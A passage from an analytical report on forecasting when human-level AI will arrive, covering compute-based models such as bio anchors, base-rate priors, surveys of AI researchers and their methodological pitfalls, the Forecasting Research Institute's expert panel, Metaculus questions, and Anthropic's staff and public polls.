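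Adding the loop moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten. The size of the effect depends on how much human labor limits AI research. Critics of Cotra's 2022 revision objected that researchers often wait for computing time, even for small experiments. A thousand automated researchers sharing the same chips would therefore not be a thousand times as productive as one.

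### Which inputs were wrong

By 2025 enough time had passed to check the growth rates. John Crox compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander's retrospective applies the results to Cotra's report. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, effective compute would increase about 600-fold at the expected rate and about 140,000-fold at the measured rate.

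Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which was a small error. Their large error was to put algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year, when the measured rate was threefold. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress toward transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody had built a transformative model to improve. If she had used the study's rate of about 1.7-fold a year, the error would have been smaller but still present. Alexander's explanation is that the study measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had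 already found most of the savings. Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

Some critics noticed the weakness before the results came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had put her effort into the wrong parts of the model, and criticized the algorithmic forecast in particular for relying on one paper. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn reran the model with faster algorithmic progress and other changes, and called 2025 to 2040 the most likely period. He also objected that Cotra had entered the halving times as fixed numbers, which made the forecast look more certain than it was. Using a range of rates would have given early dates more weight.

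When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the median moved to 2030. This is because, if methods improve threefold a year from 2020 to 2030, a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030 will be equivalent to about 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP with 2020 methods. That is close to the amount the neural-network anchor requires when feedback takes a day.

Alexander finds this encouraging, since correcting one or two inputs would have made a 2020 forecast look prescient. But the correction tests only the half of the model that Epoch AI can measure, which is how fast compute grows. Nobody will know how much compute human-level AI needs until someone builds it. The new date agrees with what many forecasters already believe, but that agreement is not an independent check. Better data in 2020 also might not have produced 2030, because a modeler who gets an implausible date may adjust another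 input.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply from the same month, argues that estimating the requirement was always the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It is too early to conclude that she did, because if human-level AI arrives around 2030, the requirement will have been near the middle of her range. Arrival in 2027 would mean that most of her anchors were much too high.

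### Starting from base rates

Two years before his takeoff model, Davidson had tried a method that needs no estimate of the brain. His *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) asks what someone should expect who knows only that researchers have pursued human-level AI since 1956 without success. Each year counts as one attempt. If the chance of success in the first year was *p*, then after *n* failures the chance in the next year is:

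*1 ÷ (1/p + n)*

The formula extends a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. Laplace's version starts with *p* = 1/2, which would have given AI's founders an even chance of succeeding within a year. Davidson instead chose *p* by looking at comparable goals, such as famous mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that a serious research field was trying to build. His central value was about 1 in 300, which gives a 14% chance of success in a field's first 50 years.

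After 64 failures, the annual chance is 1 in 364, and the chance of success in the next 16 years, to 2036, is about 4%. Davidson also counted attempts by growth in research effort and in compute. Both have risen quickly, so recent years count for more. Combining these approaches, he estimated an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

This method is a useful correction for anyone who thinks that decades of failure make success almost impossible, or that a burst of enthusiasm makes it almost certain. It is badly out of date as a forecast for 2026 because it deliberately ignores how close researchers seem to be. It therefore leaves out strong evidence, such as a system that can prove major theorems and write most of a company's code. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, said in the 2023 debate that he gave such base-rate models some weight,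 but not much.

### What the calculation adds

A compute model cannot be more reliable than its estimate of the compute required, but it can show which assumption a disagreement depends on. In one debate, Cotra and colleagues gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs. Kokotajlo (4 years) and Cotra (13 years) both reasoned from a compute model. Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute required was several hundred or several thousand times lower than Cotra's, partly because he expected models to learn mostly from tasks with quick feedback and to need only a little training on long tasks.

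Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave the 40-year estimate. He said that if he fully trusted Davidson's kind of model, he would roughly agree with Cotra. But he gave only a 50% chance that it captured most of what mattered, and if it didn't, he saw no other clear route to human-level AI. Apart from Cotra's 10% chance that all her anchors are too low, the models don't account for this doubt about their own structure, so their probability ranges are narrower than a careful reader's should be.

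By this calculation, someone who accepts both Cotra's anchors and Epoch AI's measured growth rates can keep her date of 2052 only if they expect growth to slow sharply. The estimate of how much computing power is needed is still the weakest input, and forecasters have begun to base it on evidence from AI systems instead of the brain. In the AI Futures Model, Lifland and colleagues use the length of the tasks that AI systems can already complete to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding.

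## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys ask people who work on AI when they expect a milestone. Respondents weigh hardware, algorithms and other factors themselves, so the organizers don't need to estimate how much computing power human-level AI requires. These judgments can be badly wrong, as the newest large survey shows. In December 2024, AI Impacts questioned more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and it released the results in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026.

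The British AI pioneer Donald Michie ran the oldest survey, a 1972 poll of British and American computer scientists. Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 and described it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts started its series of surveys in 2016, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019.

| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | Milestone | 50% year |
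|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2024 | More than 1,000 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI / FAOL | 2047 / 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI / FAOL | 2060 / 2164 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | Machines beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | HLMI / FAOL | 2061 / 2136 |
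| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Machines do most professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Intelligence at adult human level | about 2022 |

### The surveys before 2022

Michie's respondents chose from a list of waiting times that ended with "more than fifty years". The median choice was fifty years, which gives the 2022 date in the table. The last option had no upper limit, so nobody can tell how late the 42% who picked it expected AI to come.

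Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups and received replies from 170 of 549 people. The largest group of respondents, 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Oxford, gave a median date of 2040. The median was 2048 for 43 people from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors and the 26 from the Greek AI association. The AGI group made up 42% of the sample and pulled the overall median to 2040. Its response rate was 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. The group medians differed by at most ten years, less than the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the collection of public predictions.

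The surveys in the table use different definitions of human-level AI, so their results can't be read simply as researchers becoming more pessimistic between 2013 and 2016 and more optimistic after 2022. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that can match a typical person in most professions, while HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that respondents may not read these definitions very closely. Their milestone leaves out a tenth of economically relevant tasks and doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than human workers. It should arrive well before HLMI, because the last few tasks are presumably the hardest. Yet their respondents gave 2060, almost the same date as respondents gave for HLMI in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Perhaps many people have a rough date in mind for "human-level AI" and give it regardless of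 the exact definition.

### The 2023 round

AI Impacts ran its largest survey from October 5 to 24, 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. It contacted around 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at one of five major AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It sent them advance notice and several reminders, and offered $50 for taking part. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that nearly all the questions were the same as in 2016 and 2022, which makes the rounds easier to compare than surveys by different teams.

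To fit in more questions, AI Impacts put most of them to only a random subset of respondents. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is based on answers from 1,714 people, and the forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) on answers from 774. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

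A year earlier, the 50% dates had been 2060 and 2164. The HLMI date thus moved 13 years closer in one year, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues found that chance was unlikely to explain either shift. Inviting a wider range of authors did not cause the change either, since authors from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

The forecasts for narrower tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Part of the reason is that a task expected within a decade cannot move 13 years earlier. But respondents who had worked out their HLMI date from the steps leading to it would probably have changed their forecasts for more of those steps. ChatGPT seems to have changed respondents' general impression of how fast AI was moving more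 than their detailed expectations. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016, respondents in the later rounds put 15 further away, although they expected HLMI sooner.

The survey also estimated the date indirectly, by asking people how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it. If someone has worked on speech recognition for 12 years and thinks the area covered 40% of the distance in that time, the remaining 60% would take another 18 years at the same pace. The median estimate calculated this way was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far below the 93 years they gave for FAOL.

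This mildly supports the earlier date, though matching people in one area is a much smaller achievement than matching them in every area. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

Respondents were divided about what would follow HLMI. The median respondent gave an "even chance" that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress speeds up more than tenfold within five years, is broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years.

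In all three survey rounds up to 2023, respondents with a first degree from an Asian university expected HLMI much sooner than those with one from North America. In 2016, the Asian-educated group expected it in 30 years and the North American-educated group in 74. The technology itself doesn't explain this difference, since both groups publish at the same conferences and read the same papers.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

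The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was 75 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and about 70 years in 2023. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of the two questions, so the gap must come from the questions rather than the respondents.

Grace and colleagues point to two differences besides the choice between "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL group first had to answer several questions about particular jobs.

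The assumption about disruption can explain only part of the gap. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance of a disruption that would stop AI for good. Their overall chance of human-level AI reaches 50% in the year when their chance assuming no disruption reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That year is later than the year when the chance assuming no disruption reaches 50%, but for most people it would not be seven decades later.

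The preliminary questions may have mattered more. People in the FAOL group first gave dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and give a date for that too. They therefore had a difficult job in mind when they were asked about full automation. The HLMI group was asked about "every task" without such a reminder, although every task includes the most difficult part of the most difficult job.

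In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the dates for HLMI and full automation are inconsistent. Other answers from the same survey support him. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that, 30 years after HLMI, AI would be vastly better than people in all professions. If HLMI arrives in 2047, that would be 2077, almost four decades before the date for full automation.

The FAOL answers are probably more careful, because thinking of specific jobs brings to mind obstacles that an abstract phrase does not. But their dates may be too late if respondents focused on one occupation that is hard to automate and then added extra years to be safe. I would give the HLMI date less weight than its fame suggests, because respondents who gave it were probably picturing a machine of roughly human ability, well short of one that could do every electrician's work more cheaply.

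### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts used two methods to ask when each milestone would be reached. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability that the milestone would be reached by each. A respondent with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve with either method.

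The two halves gave different forecasts. In 2023, people who named the years reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, in 2040, while people who named the probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The wording alone changed the forecast by as much as 17 years, more than the shift between 2022 and 2023. The effect went in the same direction in all three rounds.

One plausible cause is that naming years makes arrival feel certain. Respondents asked for the year when the probability reaches 90% have to imagine human-level AI existing by then and decide only when that will be. If they are instead asked for the probability 50 years from now, they can cautiously write 40%, which leaves more than half of the probability for later or never. It isn't obvious which answer better reflects what respondents believe, so AI Impacts uses both versions and averages them.

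This problem affects the forecast dates more than the changes between surveys. AI Impacts used both versions of the question in each round, so the wording can't explain why the combined forecast fell from 37 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the combined 2022 forecast.

How a question is presented can also change the probabilities people give. In an experiment on the risk of human extinction, Karger and colleagues showed one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote in October 2025 to answer critics of the surveys, that nobody has repeated the finding and that a person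 who really means 0.0001% would be unlikely to write 5%. The problem should matter less for the date by which researchers give human-level AI a 50% chance than for very small risks.

### From thousands of answers to one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. Curves in this family can rise early or late and have a long tail. The choice of family is one of the judgments that Adamczewski points out, and it matters most for skeptical respondents.

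A survey respondent might give human-level AI a 4% chance of arriving within 10 years, 8% within 20 and 20% within 50. If the probability keeps growing by the same amount each year, it reaches 50% after 125 years. If human-level AI instead has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it has not already arrived, the probability reaches 50% after about 155 years. The second pattern gives 4%, 9% and 20% for the three periods in the survey, so it fits the respondent's answers almost as well as the first. The 30-year difference comes almost entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

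This makes the FAOL date especially uncertain. It is 93 years away, but half of the respondents gave probabilities only for years that were usually no more than 50 years away. Any of them who gave less than 50% for the last of those years never stated a median.

The method of averaging matters too. AI Impacts takes the mean of the curves year by year, but an analyst could instead find each person's own 50% year and take the median of those. In an invented example with two forecasters, both probabilities start at zero in 2025 and rise steadily, one reaching 100% in 2045 and the other in 2185. The mean curve reaches 50% in about 2043, while the median of the two 50% years (2035 and 2105) is 2070.

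| By the end of | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Mean of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 50% | 6% | 28% |
| 2043 | 90% | 11% | 51% |
| 2070 | 100% | 28% | 64% |
| 2105 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The mean curve crosses 50% in 2043. The two forecasters' own curves cross 50% in 2035 and 2105, so the median of their 50% years is 2070, halfway between them. The mean curve reaches 50% 27 years earlier than that because the first forecaster is so confident that, by 2045, their forecast alone contributes 50 percentage points to the average.

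If a third forecaster agrees exactly with the first, the 50% years are 2035, 2035 and 2105. The median drops to 2035, while the mean curve crosses 50% in 2039. The median is now the earlier of the two results, whereas with two forecasters it was the later, so neither method consistently favors early or late dates. Unlike the median, the mean curve depends on how extreme the minority is.

Averaging the years directly, without any curves, gives a third and worse result. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had a median 50% year of 2040, but the mean of their 50% years was 2081. A few people who named dates centuries away pulled the mean four decades past the median. The mean also cannot include people who answered "never".

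Adamczewski's re-analysis of the 2023 survey treats HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of the same event and combines the answers. The resulting median is 2073, 26 years later than the HLMI median of 2047 that most headlines quote. There is a good case for combining the answers. When Grace (2022) first announced the results of the 2022 round, she wrote that the HLMI forecast was biased because it left out the answers about full automation. The same objection applies to quoting 2047 alone, which omits the later FAOL forecasts.

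However, if the HLMI group pictured a generally capable machine and the FAOL group pictured the end of the last human job, an average of their answers is a forecast of neither. The combined date also depends on how much weight each question gets. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI as about FAOL, so counting every respondent equally would make the date earlier only because of how the survey was designed. The 2073 figure is most useful for showing that the same survey supports dates decades apart.

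A larger sample doesn't fix these problems. Grace and colleagues' chart shows a narrower band around the average forecast for the 2023 survey than for the 2022 survey, but only because more people took part. Individual respondents disagreed as widely as before. The band measures how precisely AI Impacts knows the average opinion of AI researchers, not how precisely they know when human-level AI will arrive.

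### Who answers

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. Most critics have focused on the questions about extinction, but the same doubt applies to the predicted dates for human-level AI, because people who consider it a serious prospect may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about it.

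Grace's reply in the *FAQ* first addresses the survey's 15% response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but put the expected rate at around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The 15% rate is respectable by that standard, and well above the 4% that a team at University College London (UCL) got when it surveyed a similar population in 2024.

The rest of the reply considers how unconcerned researchers could have dropped out. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos and affiliations, including those of MIRI and Oxford, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

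The median respondent put the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5%. The median was the same among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so there were too few committed AI safety researchers in the sample to produce that median.

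This defense of the extinction figure is convincing, but it is less complete for the dates, because Grace doesn't make the same comparison for them. If nonrespondents would have put HLMI ten years later, on average, than respondents did, the average for everyone invited would be eight and a half years later than the one AI Impacts observed. Nobody can rule out a difference of that size by studying only the respondents.

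The differences AI Impacts could measure are smaller. Women responded at 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But they make up only about a tenth of the researchers, so correcting for this would change their share of the sample by three or four percentage points. People who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. Since they expect HLMI earlier, a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

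*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the tendency of optimists to go into AI as one of the weaknesses of surveys. Reminders and payments to respondents can't correct for this.

Some critics suspect that AI Impacts shades its results to please funders who worry about AI. Grace answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to flatter funders, and that much of it goes to the respondents. Paying $50 each to about 2,000 people costs $100,000, which would be an odd expense for someone who wanted a biased sample. The argument about incentives rests on Grace's word alone, but the published results also suggest that the critics are wrong. They include a forecast of full automation in 2164, which an organization trying to create alarm about imminent AI would be unlikely to report.

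### Polls about methods

Other recent surveys cover researchers' views on the route to human-level AI instead of the date. For the best known, a presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled 475 people as part of a report on the future of AI research. In that survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025).

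The survey question did not specify a date, so the result is not a prediction that AGI is far away, although newspapers and skeptics often cite it as one. Someone who expects a new method in 2028 and AGI in 2032 could answer "very unlikely", as could someone who expects AGI in 2150. The meaning of "current AI approaches" also changes over time. Reasoning models were only just appearing when the panel did its work, and a respondent might count them as more scaling or as the missing new idea. If the majority is right, forecasts that extrapolate computing power are doubtful, because they assume that better methods will keep arriving at a steady rate. But progress over the past few years suggests that this assumption might hold.

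The UCL survey covered 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, also before reasoning models, as Tech Brew (2025) points out. It found that 51% agreed that AI research inevitably leads to AGI, but the team did not ask when. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the UCL team, says the value of such opinions lies "not in their predictive power" but in what they reveal about how researchers see the risks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a smaller 2024 survey in which 63% of AI researchers expected AGI within 20 years. That is compatible with an HLMI date in the 2040s, because most people's idea of AGI is less demanding than HLMI.

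Researchers' opinions about policy may also affect the date. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the respondents favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The HLMI forecasts assume no large-scale slowdown or halt. If governments imposed one, the 2047 date would no longer apply, even if every respondent had judged the technology perfectly.

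### What AI researchers are qualified to forecast

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", who may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of non-technical influences on AI. The distinction is useful because some survey questions are much closer to a researcher's own work than others.

Researchers are well placed to say what current systems get wrong, which of those faults look shallow, and whether progress in their own area has sped up. They also have some basis for judging whether a leading laboratory could build a particular system within a year.

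AI researchers' knowledge has limits even on technical questions. Those who publish papers do not always know what the leading companies have built but not released. Understanding how language models work also evidently did not enable researchers to predict how soon one would produce original proofs. The mathematics question was a technical one about a single ability, and researchers answered it less than two years before AI acquired that ability, but their median answer was off by 28 years.

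Forecasting HLMI and FAOL takes researchers much further beyond their expertise. To predict the dates well, they would have to know how cheap and durable robots will become, what a surgeon or an electrician does all day, and how much money investors will put into computing. Like the early forecasters, they also get no feedback on the dates they give.

Grace points out in the *FAQ* that respondents' predictions differ so widely that the average respondent must be fairly inaccurate, though the group's combined judgment could still be good. But combining answers cancels out errors only when respondents make different ones. If most of them underestimate AI for the same reason, such as extrapolating from the slower progress of their early careers, the average will be wrong too.

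Grace defends the surveys on more modest grounds. Governments already act on guesses about the future when they regulate AI or decline to, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are usually better than unstated ones. The results also settle disputes about what researchers believe. Researchers who published at the field's main conferences gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, so the field does not regard it as science fiction.

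However, the published forecasts are out of date. The 2047 date comes from answers collected in October 2023, and the newest round's answers were published 21 months after they were collected. Respondents' forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release, and a great deal has happened since. It would be surprising if a survey of the same people in December 2026 gave a date as late as 2047, but the size of the revision is hard to guess. Forecasting panels address this problem more directly by questioning the same people repeatedly, and they include some people whose skill at prediction has already been tested.

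## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and public polls

A forecasting panel can question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can see who has changed their mind, whereas different people may answer each round of AI Impacts' surveys. On a prediction platform, users can revise their forecasts at any time. Panels and platforms also set resolution rules, which state in advance what will settle a question, so that the answers can eventually be scored. Some panels recruit superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

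### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it monthly through 2028. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes the aim as mapping the full range of views among experts and the public. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute picked its experts for their standing.

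Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation. Readers can use these explanations to check whether panelists who give the same date also agree on other points.

The panel's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

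The condition makes these dates earlier than unconditional ones would be. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year when this would happen. Strictly, they were forecasting a vote. The panel could agree years after the technology arrives if panelists wait for proof that it outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation, or early if an impressive system persuades them before anyone has checked most of those occupations.

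The institute's announcement also defines AGI in two ways. The main text requires a machine to match a 90th-percentile professional and limits its running cost, while a footnote refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks and mentions no cost. A machine could reach the 90th percentile well before it matched the best person in a field, so a panelist using the footnote's definition might reasonably have given a later year.

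Asking the same people twice is most useful for tracking changes of opinion. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

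Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small changes for nine months in which AI improved quickly. Some participants changed their forecasts more, with 15% raising them by more than one level and 11% lowering them by more than one.

In the second round, experts gave a mean 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, unless many of them think AI could rival agriculture in impact without matching professionals in every occupation. Some of the difference arises because the 35% is a mean, which a few very high estimates can raise, whereas the AGI figures are medians, which those estimates would hardly affect.

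### The dispute over a 23% chance

In its November 2025 white paper, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that the institute had not asked the experts for that probability. It had asked them what percentage of panelists, at the end of 2030, would choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the scenario that best matched what had happened.

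As Bouchard noted, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote doesn't necessarily have a 55% chance of winning. A candidate with a steady lead of that size might be almost certain to win.

The blogger titotal took up the argument and worked through the numbers in a December 2025 post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. A simplified version of the example starts with a panelist who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The average expected share is then:

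*0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%*

The institute scores answers by squared error, so panelists do best by reporting this average, which is 36% for a panelist with a 23% belief. If it scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share expected in the more likely case.

Under the same assumptions, a panelist who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably also gave a plain probability of rapid progress. Nobody can tell how many did, so the published 23% can't be converted into a reliable estimate of what the experts believed.

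By December 2 the institute had corrected the white paper, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but they can count the panel's votes, so the institute can reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that even a panelist who would call any outcome "rapid" can usefully predict how the others will vote.

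In titotal's view, a panelist's forecast of the vote mixes their opinion of AI with their opinion of the panel. Someone who expects half the votes to go to "rapid" may think that progress is hard to predict, or that the other panelists will answer at random. The proposed remedy was to ask panelists for their own probability as well as their forecast of the vote, and score only the vote forecast. That would keep the incentive and show what panelists believe, but it would make the survey longer.

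Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists could not choose near-stagnation, so the options might have pulled their answers toward faster progress. One of the white paper's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The software part, at least, was less ambitious than it looked, because within months Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon at 50% success, although test tasks are tidier than freelance jobs.

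The 2026 AGI question avoids confusing shares with probabilities because it asks for the probability of a majority. The answers still combine a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panel. For a date decades away, uncertainty about AI is probably much larger than uncertainty about the panel.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and it combines its users' answers into a community prediction. It has two long-running questions about AGI, both opened in 2020.

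*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), posted by the user Anthony, sets the lower standard. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the system should handle tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, from an image, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must do all the tasks and be able to explain how it works.

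Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is the source of the dates that newspapers usually quote. It also requires a single system, and sets four tests:

- The system reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text, as set out in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site.
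- With a suitable robot body, it assembles a complicated model car from written instructions.
- It averages at least 90% on a broad set of academic exam questions and gets at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

Current models can probably meet the exam and programming standards, which date from the start of the decade, so the forecast now depends mostly on the long Turing test and the car assembly. The Turing test has the same drawback as the one in Kurzweil's bet, because companies have little reason to build a machine that hides what it can do. The four tests also differ greatly from the expert panel's definition. A system could pass all four and still be a poor lawyer, while one that outperformed nine out of ten lawyers might be unable to assemble the car.

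80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast for general AI fell from 50 years away to seven by the end of 2024. The table shows the community's forecasts since then, with the dates by which it gave a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of general AI.

| Forecast made | 25% | 50% | 75% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | Metaculus |
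| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 | Metaculus |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | Not given | 80,000 Hours |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | Metaculus |

The median moved later by more than three years during 2025 and then most of the way back. The forecasting company FutureSearch found a similar pattern in the published timelines of well-known forecasters. Most shortened their timelines between 2023 and 2025 and lengthened them during 2025. Everyone who revised a timeline between January and April 2026 shortened it again. When forecasters change direction together, they are probably reacting to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests.

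In mid-2026 the Metaculus median date was still seven months later than in February 2025, despite a year and a half of rapid progress. Over the same period, the gap between the 25% and 75% dates narrowed from more than 11 years to less than nine.

The median forecast for weakly general AI has been even less stable. It moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year, according to The Decoder. January 2026 passed without a qualifying announcement, and by the middle of the year the median was September 2027. Models that prove new theorems should easily meet the SAT requirement, so the question may remain open partly because few companies have a reason to test one system on such an odd collection of tasks.

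Metaculus's forecasts are not quite consistent. Its users expect superintelligent AI about 28 months after the first weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. The two medians come from different groups, with 357 forecasters on the superintelligence question and about 1,900 on general AI, and medians can't strictly be added. But the mismatch would also make sense if users expected AI to manage most intellectual work before it could assemble the model car.

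### Anthropic's polls of its staff and the public

Opinion polls reach people who don't take part in panels or forecasting sites. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and American adults mostly the same questions, and it published the results in October. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

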